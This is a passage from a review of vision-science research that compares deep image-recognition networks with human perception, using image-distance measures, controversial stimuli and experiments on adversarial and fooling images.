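The Jacobian describes a network's behaviour only for images very close to the one where it is computed. Suppose a response is $x^2$, where $x$ is the value of a pixel that starts at 0. The slope there is 0, so the predicted threshold is infinite, but a change of 2 raises the response to 4. Malo and Simoncelli found that the linear approximation was reliable in their own models well beyond the smallest changes, but the responses of deep networks can curve more sharply. The analysis also has to be repeated for every photograph, because the same pattern may be visible on sky and hidden on gravel.

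The noise assumption alone can determine whether a network appears to agree with people. In the two-pixel example, the first response changes three times as much as the second. If its noise is also three times as large, both sensitivities are 1 and the predicted ratio falls from 3 to 1. A human ratio of 1.2 is then close to the prediction, although the network hasn't changed. Berardino and colleagues and Feather and colleagues assume equal noise, but the variability of real neurons typically grows with their response.

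In *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026) instead estimate the noise from human choices and let it differ between images. Their model roughly matches the best existing measures at predicting choices about distorted photographs. But fitting the model also adjusts how it weights and combines the network's features, so a good result no longer tests the network alone.

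Even a correct set of thresholds would reveal little about categories, and testing whether a tiny adversarial perturbation changes people's answers requires a separate experiment. Kamao and colleagues add that a few patterns are useful for choosing between models but can't map the whole range of images that look the same to a person.

### Newer measures of image distance

Engineers need to measure how different two images look, for example to judge compression, and several recent measures use deep networks to do this. LPIPS and DISTS are two such measures, and DISTS gives more weight to texture. Both were partly tuned on human judgements, and researchers have begun to attack them with synthesised images.

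In *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data*, Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that uses no ratings. They train a network to remove noise from photographs. To measure the distance between two images, they add noise to both at many strengths and compare the network's errors on each. In a MAD competition, they fixed the pixel error and changed the image to minimise each measure in turn. With a typical error of about 81 brightness steps, minimising their measure still gave clean images with the main structure of the original. Minimising DISTS left obvious artefacts, and other measures left artefacts even with an error of about 14 steps.

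These are real failures of the older measures if people find the images as bad as they look in print, but Ohayon and colleagues judged them by eye and ran no experiment with participants. The contest may also favour their measure, because a network that removes noise can act as an image prior. Their measure could then yield images that look natural but still differ plainly from the original.

*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion (2026)* uses synthesised textures to compare similarity measures, assuming that two pieces of a real texture look more alike than a real piece and a synthesised one. Across 10,000 pairs of each kind, DreamSim, a measure trained on human choices, was consistent with this assumption more often than LPIPS or DISTS. This result favours DreamSim only where people can see the difference. The texture experiments showed that people often confuse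 good synthesised textures with photographs, and a measure that separates those is more sensitive than people are.

Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, use the Jacobian to define a distance between images. Their network, a self-supervised transformer, represents each patch of an image with 384 numbers after its first block. They calculate how strongly the final output depends on each direction in those numbers, average the result over 100 photographs, and keep the 64 directions that matter most. The distance is mainly the difference between two images along these directions. Across four databases, its average rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.926, against 0.900 for DISTS and 0.802 for a version of LPIPS. Saini and colleagues found the directions without using ratings, but they used some ratings to choose settings such as the number of directions.

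Calculating the sensitivity separately for each reference image, instead of averaging it, lowered the correlation on 1,000 pairs from 0.861 to 0.679. The separate calculation is closer to the eigendistortion method, but the lower correlation isn't strong evidence against local predictions of thresholds, because estimates from one image are noisy and many of the rated distortions are far above threshold.

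The main part of JLD also reduces the 588 pixel values in each patch to 64 numbers, so by design at least 89% of the possible directions of change have no effect on it, to a first approximation. Saini and colleagues tested eight photographs with a typical pixel error of about 2.5 steps. Changes made to maximise the main part of JLD raised it to 134 times its value for random noise of the same size, but raised LPIPS to only 1.23 times its value for that noise. Changes made to have little effect on JLD gave ratios of 1.23 for JLD and 14.5 for LPIPS. The two measures are therefore sensitive to very different faint changes. Saini and colleagues compared these images only with other measures, not with people's judgements, so the results don't show which measure better matches what people see.

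They did ask ten people about 40 cases in which measures disagreed on which of two distorted images was closer to the original. JLD matched the majority in 24 of the 28 cases where it could be scored, and DISTS in 14 of 26. A larger contest, in the style of Ma et al. and based on existing ratings, was closer. At each of nine levels of distortion, one measure was used to choose two images that the other rated as almost equally distorted. The measure used to choose them won the round if people clearly preferred the image it had rated closer to the original. JLD and DISTS each won six of their nine rounds in that role, although their overall correlations with those ratings were nearly the same, 0.892 and 0.885. In some images chosen using DISTS, JLD overestimated the harm done by moving a patch to the wrong place. Some images chosen using JLD were heavily sharpened, but DISTS rated them as about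 as distorted as images with light noise.

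## When two networks disagree about an image, which one do people side with?

The contests between JLD and DISTS concerned how badly distorted an image looks. Networks that classify images can disagree more sharply, because one may label an image 7 while another labels it 3. A *controversial stimulus* is an image chosen or synthesised so that two or more models make clearly different predictions about it. The experimenter shows it to people and checks whether they give the first network's answer, the second's or neither.

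### Scoring a disagreement

To find such images, a program needs a number that is high only when two networks clearly contradict each other. Golan and colleagues had every network give a separate probability for each digit. A network could then report two digits in the same image, or none, as a person might. If network A is meant to report digit $a$ and network B to report digit $b$, the score of an image $x$ is

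$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(b \mid x),\; p_B(b \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(a \mid x)\,\}$$

Suppose A gives an image a probability of 0.95 of containing a 7 and 0.05 of containing a 3, while B gives 0.90 for the 3 and 0.20 for the 7. The score is the smallest of the four terms 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, so it is 0.80, which passes the threshold of 0.75. If B gave the 7 a probability of 0.70 instead, the score would drop to 0.30. B would then give both digits a high probability, so a person who answered "7" would not clearly contradict it.

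A minimum is hard to raise by following gradients, because only the smallest term affects it. In the example, the program would adjust only B's probability for the 7 until another term became the smallest. Golan and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation that depends on all four terms at first and comes closer to the true minimum in two later rounds. They started from random noise, so any shape that people recognise in the finished image must come from the networks. If they had started from a real 3, the finished image might still look like a 3 only because the program had left parts of it unchanged.

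The experimenter can search for a controversial stimulus without knowing what the image really shows, because people can be asked about it once it is finished. This is an advantage over adversarial perturbations. Someone who alters a photograph of a bear until a network answers "clock" assumes that people would still say "bear". That is safe for tiny changes, but after a large one people might say "clock" too, and then the network would be right. With a controversial stimulus, the two networks give different answers, so people cannot agree with both. If A answers "7" and B answers "3", then B is wrong when people see a 7, A is wrong when they see a 3, and both are wrong when they see no digit.

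This method is a broader version of MAD competition, which holds one model's response fixed while changing another's. It misses mistakes that the two networks share, because an image that misleads both in the same way isn't controversial. The method also works outside vision. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) tested language models with pairs of sentences chosen so that two models disagreed about which sentence was more likely to occur in natural text.

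### Handwritten digits and small photographs

The first experiment by Golan and colleagues compared nine models trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Six were *discriminative*, meaning they had learned only to map images to labels. Two were *generative*, meaning they had learned what images of each digit look like and classified a new image by choosing the digit that made it most probable.

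The simpler generative model, Gaussian KDE, compares the new image with every training example, pixel by pixel. The other, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), has a separate network for each digit that can draw many versions of it. To classify an image, ABS searches for the version of each digit that best accounts for the image, then compares how well these versions account for it. The ninth model, CapsuleNet Recon, similarly redraws the image as each of the ten digits and checks which redrawing fits best.

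Thirty people saw 820 images, 20 controversial ones for each of the 36 pairs of models and 100 ordinary digits. They rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100%, and could give a high rating to several digits or to none. A model's score is the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings over all images and digits, averaged over the 30 people.

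Images on which two discriminative networks disagreed mostly looked like nothing to people, so both networks were wrong. A lack of training on meaningless images doesn't seem to be the reason, because one of the networks had also been trained on scrambled digits, letters and patches of photographs, all labelled as containing no digit, and it still detected digits in images that people could not read. Traces of digits did appear when one of the two networks had been adversarially trained with a cap on the length of the perturbation, and people's readings tended to match that network's. When a discriminative network was paired with one of the generative models or CapsuleNet Recon, the image was nearly always a recognisable digit, and it matched the other model's classification.

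The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Two groups of 30 people took part, and each group rated its own set of 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs. ABS reportedly doesn't work on photographs, so the seven models included a hybrid called JEM-20. It has the same design as Wide-ResNet, one of the discriminative models, but it learned both to label photographs and, at the same time, to estimate how typical an image is of the photographs it learned from. Before it labels an image, it adjusts the image in 20 small steps to make it more typical.

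The table gives the scores of ten of the sixteen models:

| Images | Model | Controversial images only | Ordinary images only | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ABS (generative) | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.699 |
| Digits | CapsuleNet Recon | 0.566 | 0.912 | 0.643 |
| Digits | Gaussian KDE (generative) | 0.621 | 0.675 | 0.632 |
| Digits | Adversarially trained, length capped | 0.565 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
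| Digits | Small convolutional network | 0.434 | 0.919 | 0.516 |
| Photographs | JEM-20 (hybrid) | 0.351 | 0.827 | 0.434 |
| Photographs | Adversarially trained, each pixel capped | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.387 |
| Photographs | VGG16, first trained on ImageNet | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.302 |
| Photographs | Wide-ResNet | 0.162 | 0.795 | 0.268 |
| Photographs | Gaussian KDE (generative) | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.114 |

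ABS came first for digits and JEM-20 for photographs, both by a statistically significant margin. Neither reached the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

On ordinary images alone, the order changes. ABS did worse on ordinary digits than all six discriminative networks, which scored between 0.887 and 0.921. On ordinary photographs, the VGG16 that was first trained on ImageNet beat JEM-20. The overall winner therefore depends on the mix of images. Seven out of eight images in these experiments were controversial, and a test using mostly ordinary digits would have had a different winner. Golan and colleagues treat the two rankings as complementary, and point out that a model that worked as people do would come first on both.

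In the interview published by the Zuckerman Institute, Kriegeskorte concludes from the results that generative computations play an important role in human recognition, after a quick discriminative first guess. The original study more cautiously presents this as one interpretation, and some of its checks support it. Unlike the other networks, ABS has a separate network for each digit. But ten discriminative networks, each assigned one digit, produced images no more readable than a single network did. Classifiers that used features learned from ImageNet also fell well short of ABS.

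The photographs give weaker support for the idea that generative networks match people's judgements better. On the controversial ones, JEM-20 did not differ significantly from the two adversarially trained networks, which are purely discriminative, so its overall lead over them came from the ordinary photographs. Gaussian KDE, which is generative, did worst of all. The most informative comparison is between JEM-20 and Wide-ResNet, which have the same design, and JEM-20 scored more than twice as high on controversial images. But JEM-20 also adjusts its input before labelling it, so what it learned may not be the only reason for the difference.

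The instructions for the photographs may also have influenced the results. In pilot runs, some people gave zeros to everything that didn't look like a natural photograph. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to give that category at least 25%, and offered a bonus for detecting hard cases. This made the ratings more informative but discouraged people from answering that an image showed nothing, which probably helped networks that classify noise as objects.

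### Choosing images by what they would reveal

The controversiality score applies to one pair of models and one image at a time. *Bayesian optimal experimental design* is a more general method from statistics. The experimenter assigns each model a probability of being right, calculates how much each possible experiment should reduce the uncertainty, and runs the one that should reduce it most.

Suppose models A and B are equally likely to be right. For one image, A gives a probability of 0.9 that a person will answer "7", and B gives 0.2. If the person answers "7", the probability that A is right rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. If the person answers "3", it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. Averaged over both answers, this removes 0.40 bits of the initial one bit of uncertainty about which model is right. For a clearly written 7, both models might give 0.95, and then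 no answer would change the odds between them.

Golan and colleagues regarded this as the ideal but used their simpler score, because the calculation needs strong assumptions about how a network's output relates to people's answers. A review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Kriegeskorte, announced in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), connects recent work on optimising images to this statistical theory. Experimenters usually apply the theory to features such as the order and timing of trials, but *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) applies it to the images themselves. It calls the resulting sets "optimized" rather than "optimal" because a gradual search may miss the best set.

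Guo and colleagues used this approach to compare six networks as models of how alike two faces look. A single face can't be controversial in such a test, because the networks' predictions concern the order of several pairs from least to most alike. The program therefore adjusts a whole set of faces together. It treats each network in turn as the true model of human vision and has one copy of it produce an artificial set of judgements. It then compares these judgements with the predictions of a second copy, which went through the same training from different random starting weights, and with those of the other five networks. If $r_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation with the second copy and $r_{\text{rival}}$ is the correlation with the closest rival, the value of the set is

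$$u = -e^{-10\,(r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{rival}})}$$

The program averages $u$ over all the networks and changes the faces to raise the average. If $r_{\text{same}}$ is 0.8 and a rival network's correlation is 0.9, the experiment would pick the wrong network, and $u$ is about −2.72. Lowering the rival's correlation to 0.7 raises $u$ to −0.37, but lowering it further to 0.2 raises $u$ only to about −0.002. The program therefore mostly changes the faces to separate networks that the experiment would still confuse.

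The second copy matters because two copies of the same network do not agree perfectly. If they agree with each other no better than either agrees with a network of the other kind, the experiment can't distinguish the two kinds.

Each network also has 16 stages, and nobody knows in advance which best matches people. Treating all 96 stages as separate models would waste much of the experiment on distinguishing neighbouring stages of the same network, which tend to be alike. The program instead uses whichever stage of each network fits best, and is meant only to distinguish one network from another.

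### Which network judges faces as people do?

All six networks share the VGG16 design but differ in their training. Two learned to identify people, one from photographs and the other from synthetic faces. Two more, one trained on photographs and the other on synthetic faces, are *autoencoders*, which learn to compress a face into a short list of numbers and redraw it. The fifth learned *inverse rendering*, which means estimating the settings a graphics program used to draw a synthetic face, including the head shape, skin, expression, angle and light. The sixth learned to name the objects in ImageNet and had no special training on faces.

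Guo and colleagues tested these networks on three types of face. The first two came from the graphics program that had supplied the synthetic training faces. Faces of the first type looked straight ahead. In the second type, the heads were turned, and the two faces in each pair differed by 45 degrees so that comparing them pixel by pixel would be misleading. A GAN generated the third type, which looked like photographs.

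Each type had 12 sets of random pairs and 12 sets of optimised pairs. The optimisation kept faces plausible by limiting the graphics program's settings or by penalising images in which a face detector found no clear face. In total, 864 people ranked pairs by how different the two faces looked, with 12 people for each of the 72 sets.

| Type of face | Random pairs | Optimised pairs |
|---|---|---|
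| Synthetic, facing forward | No significant differences | The identification network and the autoencoder trained on synthetic faces did worse than the other four |
| Synthetic, turned heads | Best: inverse rendering, identification (synthetic), autoencoder (photographs) | Inverse rendering and the autoencoder trained on photographs beat the other four |
| Photorealistic | Identification (photographs) beat the other five | Identification (photographs) and object recognition beat the other four |

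For the forward-facing heads, differences between the networks appeared only with optimised pairs. For example, networks trained on photographs predicted people's judgements better than the same kinds of network trained on synthetic faces, even though the test faces were synthetic. For the turned heads, random pairs already separated the top three networks from the weakest two. Optimised pairs also put inverse rendering and the photograph-trained autoencoder ahead of the identification network, the third of the top three, and widened the existing gaps. The difference in transformed correlation between inverse rendering and the synthetic-trained autoencoder grew from 0.07 to 0.31.

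Optimisation wasn't always necessary. The photorealistic faces varied so much in lighting, background and appearance that random pairs were enough to identify a leader.

The type of face changed the ranking much more than the optimisation did. Inverse rendering was among the best models for both types of synthetic face but not for photorealistic faces, where the network trained to identify people from photographs did best. That network was among the weakest for random pairs of turned heads. Testing only one type of face could therefore have favoured a model that did poorly on another.

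When Guo and colleagues combined all six conditions, three networks did equally well and better than the rest: inverse rendering, identification from photographs, and object recognition. The researchers suggest that people judge faces by underlying properties, such as the shape of the head, and largely disregard angle and lighting. The autoencoders may have done worse because redrawing a picture requires a network to keep details that people ignore when they compare faces.

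Inverse rendering had an advantage because two of the three types of test face came from the program whose settings it had learned to recover. Familiarity with the program can't fully explain its result, since two other networks had learned from the same program and did worse overall. But the study tested only one network design and one version of each training task, so other ways of learning to identify faces, for example, might rank differently.

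No network came close to the noise ceiling, and the gap was wider for optimised pairs than for random ones. The stage that best predicted people's judgements also depended on the faces shown. It was in the middle of the network for forward-facing heads and near the end for the two best networks on photorealistic faces. For turned heads, it was early in some networks and late in others. If one stage of these networks matched the human representation of faces, it should have predicted judgements best each time.

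### When both networks are robust

In the experiments with digits and tiny photographs, people tended to side with adversarially trained (robust) networks over ordinary ones. That shows only that robust networks are closer to people than ordinary networks. To find out how close, Reznik and colleagues tested four robust ImageNet networks against one another: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four had been adversarially trained with changes to each pixel value limited to 4 brightness steps.

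In the earlier study, people often could not recognise the images produced when robust networks competed, so Reznik and colleagues searched for images with a pretrained generator, BigGAN. They adjusted 128 values that controlled the details of the picture and two that controlled the mixture of the two target categories. The eight categories included lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. For each of the six pairs of networks and each of the 56 ways to assign them two different categories, they kept the three images on which the networks disagreed most, for a total of 1,008 images.

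Sixty people each judged 168 of these images, and every image received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They didn't know that the labels came from two networks. Each network agreed with people about half the time on the images made to target it: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the image 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

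These four scores had to average 50%, whatever people answered, so that average doesn't show that the networks failed, even though guessing would also give 50%. Each image had only two possible answers, one from each of the two networks it targeted, so every response agreed with exactly one of them. The two networks' scores on the images made for them therefore add up to 100%. Since all four networks were targeted by the same number of images, the average over the four is always 50%.

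No network stood out in the six contests. The share of responses that favoured one network ranged from 42.1% to 57.9%, and none of these shares differed significantly from an even split. If one network had matched people closely enough to score 86%, the other three would have averaged 38%.

Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to check that such a result was possible. They used each network in turn to generate the responses of 60 simulated participants, adding enough noise that the participants disagreed about as much as real people do. The network that generated the responses then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images made to target it. If one of the four networks had drawn category boundaries where people do, the experiment would very probably have identified it.

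The even split in the targeted scores shows that each network has many errors of its own, but not how common such errors are among images that nobody selected. Even if all four networks agreed with people about nearly every image the generator can make, the program would search out the few exceptions. At least one network would be wrong about each of them, and the errors would again be shared roughly equally.

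The result held for images that people found clear. Where all ten people gave the same answer, the networks' scores ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%. For responses that participants called certain, the scores ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%, although the majority answer among other people predicted those responses at least 92.6% of the time. In these scores too, a gain for one network must be a loss for another, but they show that none of the four did much better than the others.

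A second measure takes confidence into account, and both networks in a pair can do well on it. A network scores above zero if it prefers its category more strongly on images where people agree with it than on images where they don't, and a perfect match scores 1. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102, both significantly above zero, unlike the scores of the two transformers. The four networks' scores did not differ significantly from one another, so they give little reason to prefer convolutional networks.

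The networks did much better on images that targeted other networks. Each of the four agreed with 64.6% to 72.0% of people's responses to images made from pairs of the other three. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 more robust networks that had played no part in making the images, and their agreement with people averaged 67.3%. That figure is not mathematically fixed, since an untargeted network could agree with people on every image. It is therefore the better guide to how human-like robust networks are on these images.

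An untargeted network's agreement with people should be compared with how often two individual people agree, which was 81.3%. The people were untargeted too, since nobody has made images that target one particular person. Their agreement is lower than the 85% or more for the majority because one person's answer is a less reliable prediction than the majority answer of nine. The best of the 17 networks agreed with people 73.2% of the time and the worst 60.7%. On average, the networks were a little more than halfway between chance and the rate at which people agree with one another.

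Pairs of these networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. If all robust networks had learned the same wrong boundary between, say, lions and dogs, they would agree with one another much more than with people. The images seem instead to exploit peculiarities of the two targeted networks that other networks mostly lack. This fits the metamer experiments, in which networks often failed to recognise metamers generated from a different network.

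In the digit experiment, each model was a target of only 160 of the 720 controversial images, so its score above depends mostly on images made to separate other models. These are an easier test than images made to expose the model's own mistakes.

Among the 17 networks, agreement with people had no statistically significant correlation with size, accuracy or resistance to adversarial perturbations. The sample is small and contains only highly ranked robust networks, so it could easily miss a moderate relationship.

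Robustness might not help here because adversarial training covers only images very close to the training photographs. A picture halfway between a lion and a golden retriever is not close to any photograph of either animal, so the training doesn't determine how the network should classify it. People still tend to agree about such pictures. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying networks that also learn what images of each category look like, as ABS and JEM-20 do, but nobody has yet run this test on such networks with ImageNet photographs.

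## Do images that change a network's answer also change people's answers?

Controversial images compare two networks. An experimenter can also test a single network by altering an image until the network's answer changes, then checking whether people's answers change too. For several years most researchers assumed people's answers wouldn't change, because two discoveries had made networks and people seem completely different.

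### Why the split seemed complete

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a photograph could make a network misclassify it. In the best-known example, from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that this pattern changes each pixel by less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so such a file can't store it.

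The other discovery was the *fooling image*, a meaningless pattern that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) made such images with an evolutionary algorithm and described some of them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Some looked like television static, and others had regular shapes such as repeated lines. One network labelled a patch of coloured static "armadillo" and a set of slanting lines "baseball".

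Hardly anyone had tested people on either kind of image. The panda is also a poor test of how people recognise things. Zhou and Firestone (2019) argue in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that a change too faint for a screen to show never reaches the part of the brain that recognises pandas. People may fail to respond to it only because of the limits of screens and eyes.

### Perturbed photographs in a brief glimpse

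Elsayed and colleagues relied on the tendency of perturbations made for one network to fool others, because nobody can compute a gradient through a person. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, which makes it more likely to fool a system it wasn't designed for. They also added a layer that blurs the image away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 of the 255 brightness steps. A change that large is visible, but someone with time to look will usually still name the original object.

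In each trial, one of 38 participants saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two answers, such as "dog" and "cat". Some images had a perturbation towards the wrong answer. Others had the same kind of perturbation turned upside down, so that it was just as strong but no longer matched the photograph. On two networks not used to make the images, the upright perturbations produced the wrong answer 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

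People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, in which the average error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations than with the upside-down ones.

More mistakes don't show that people saw what the networks predicted, because with only two answers to choose from, anyone who fails to see the dog has a good chance of choosing "cat". Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials in which both answers were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". If the perturbation only spoiled the picture, people would pick "dog" half the time. In all three groups of images (pets, vegetables, and spiders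 and snakes), people picked the answer the perturbation favoured significantly more than half the time. The bias was clear when they answered quickly but not significant when they answered slowly.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that these images fool people who have little time to look at them. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, and the error rate was still higher with upright perturbations (13.5%) than with upside-down ones (8.9%). They don't take this as proof that the bias persists when people look for longer, because such a strong pattern may cover the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, and the upside-down version would cover different parts.

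### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone tested fooling images and several kinds of perturbed image on 1,800 people. In most of their experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled each picture, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the label. A strikingly high number of participants agreed with the network more often than expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone reported this measure because raw accuracy depends on things like attention and motivation.

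Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the network:

| Images | Choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images with regular shapes | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Same images | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
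| Same images | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | Which of 8 images fits a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits | The 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small noisy patch | Target label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | Target label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

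The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone who guesses at random on 48 images will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone's method counted people as agreeing with the network if they matched it at least twice, and also counted half of those who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, by this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would agree with the network. A person who matched it twice and disagreed 46 times would count as much as one who matched it every time. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half the images.

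The average agreement of 10% is still almost five times chance, so people weren't just guessing. But it came mostly from certain images, such as one that plainly looked like a chain-link fence and that the network labelled "chainlink fence". On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at chance or below. For at least three quarters of the 48, the label people chose most often wasn't the network's. However, Zhou and Firestone point out that the network's label was among the five labels people chose most often for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

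### How the offered labels change the result

People may recognise nothing in these images and still often choose the network's label by ruling out labels that obviously don't fit. Suppose an image contains a curved orange shape, and 20 of a network's 1,000 labels would suit it, including the one the network gives. A person chooses between that label and three others. If the other three come at random from the full list, they will rarely suit the shape, and the person will choose the network's label about 97% of the time. If all three also suit the shape, the person can only guess and will choose the network's label 25% of the time, even though the image is the same.

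Dujmović and colleagues tested two groups of 100 people on ten of the fooling images. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano". The competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With competing labels like these, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above chance. With random competing labels, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network was more than 99% confident in its label with all 999 alternatives available.

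Zhou and Firestone had tried to guard against this problem by offering the network's second choice as the alternative. But when a network assigns more than 99% confidence to one label, its second choice has almost no support and may not be the label people find most tempting.

Competing labels chosen by hand have the opposite weakness. An experimenter may choose labels that suit the picture better than the network's does, and then people will score below chance even if the network's label captures something they can see. This happened when Dujmović and colleagues used 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. People chose the network's label well above chance when the alternatives were random, and slightly below chance when they were picked to suit the image. So neither percentage measures how far people and networks agree in general. The drop between them shows that people could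 narrow the answer down but seldom pick out the network's label.

The choice of image matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had made five fooling images for each category, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like a member of that category. New participants then labelled the selected images. They agreed with the network far more often than chance on the images judged the best likenesses and less often than chance on those judged the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. Choosing images this way was bound to produce some difference, but if the network's representation of a penguin, for example, resembled a person's, even the worst of the five penguin images should have looked slightly like a penguin.

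How the images are made also has a large effect. With ten possible answers, people agreed with the network on about 26% of the images made to fool networks trained on photographs, but they did no better than chance on static made to fool a network trained on handwritten digits. Dujmović and colleagues also used gradients to make new static for two networks trained on photographs, and people did no better than chance on any single image. Zhou and Firestone had found agreement above chance for all eight of their static images, but they had noticed that on close inspection these often contained a small shape near the middle, which may have helped people pick the network's answer.

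Zhou and Firestone offer a defence that most of these results do not refute. People distinguish between looking *like* something and looking as if it *is* that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog. A classifier cannot make that distinction and must pick the best label it has. When people are also forced to choose a label, they agree with networks more than expected. This account of the data is reasonable, but it makes the agreement much less informative about vision, because two systems can both connect orange curves with volcanoes without recognising volcanoes in the same way.

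### Subtle changes without time pressure

People's answers about a perturbed photograph of a dog depend mostly on the dog, which makes any influence of the perturbation hard to detect. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore showed two versions of the same photograph side by side, so that the dog gave no reason to choose one over the other. Participants chose, with no time limit, which version looked more like, say, a cat. Each pixel value could change by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps.

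Three experiments, each with almost 400 people, used different pairs:

- In one, both versions started from a photograph of a cat, and the program made one of them more cat-like to the networks and the other less so. The question makes good sense, but people might simply pick the sharper picture.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. This matches the strength of the two patterns, though not how visible they are on that photograph. A further check confirmed that the unflipped versions looked more distorted but found that people weren't choosing on that basis.
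- In the last, one version had a perturbation towards one category and the other towards a second, for example "elephant" and "clock". Participants sometimes had to pick the more elephant-like image and sometimes the more clock-like one.

The last design gives the most convincing evidence that people's answers shift in the same direction as the network's, because someone who always picks the sharper or less distorted image will choose the same one whichever question is asked, and so will score 50% overall. But the question can sound absurd, since people may have to say which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat.

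In all three experiments, people favoured the image that the networks predicted. Averaged over the four perturbation strengths, the bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. It grew with perturbation strength and was statistically significant even at the weakest setting, where no pixel value changed by more than two steps.

A statistically significant bias can still be very small. In the experiment with two target categories, people chose the predicted image 52% of the time at the weakest setting. A network that was not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation decides the answer on some trials and the rest are coin tosses, then it decided 4% of people's answers and about 71% of the network's.

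The experiment could detect such a small effect only because so many people took part. The standardised effect size at that setting, which is the average bias divided by the spread of participants' scores, was 0.18, so a bias of 2 points implies a spread of about 11 points. One person's score would be almost uninformative, but averaging over 389 people reduces the uncertainty from 11 points to about 0.6. The effect also varied greatly across images. The correlation between people's bias on each image and an uninvolved network's bias was between 0.13 and 0.29.

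The perturbations also did not change what people thought the photographs showed. Participants who were asked to name the object in a single image made few errors, even with the strongest perturbations. The experiments show that people are sensitive to some of the faint patterns that networks use, but that these patterns affect networks' answers far more.

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether the type of network matters. Perturbations from a convolutional network (51.5%) and a transformer (52.5%) both biased people, and the difference wasn't significant. When people compared the two directly, at the strongest setting, they chose the transformer's image as more like the target about 60% of the time. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to choose the image whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation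 was only 0.16. Because perturbations from two different designs both affect people, Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the sensitivity that people and networks share to patterns in natural images rather than to any similarity between a network's layout and the brain's.

### Larger shifts with robust networks

These perturbations all came mainly from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust ones and got much larger effects. They compared four versions of ResNet50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with perturbations of length up to 1, 3 or 10. They altered photographs to move a network's answer either away from the correct category or towards a particular wrong one. They showed each image for 200 milliseconds to people, 119 in all, who picked one of nine categories, such as dog, frog,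 bird or crab.

Gaziv and colleagues call the maximum length of the change the *pixel budget*, and their main results concern a budget of 30. On this scale, the two most different images possible are about 388 apart, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of length 30, spread evenly over all the values in the image, alters each value by about 20 brightness steps. This is plainly visible, and ten times the typical change used in training the network that worked best, but a random change of this length doesn't affect what people recognise.

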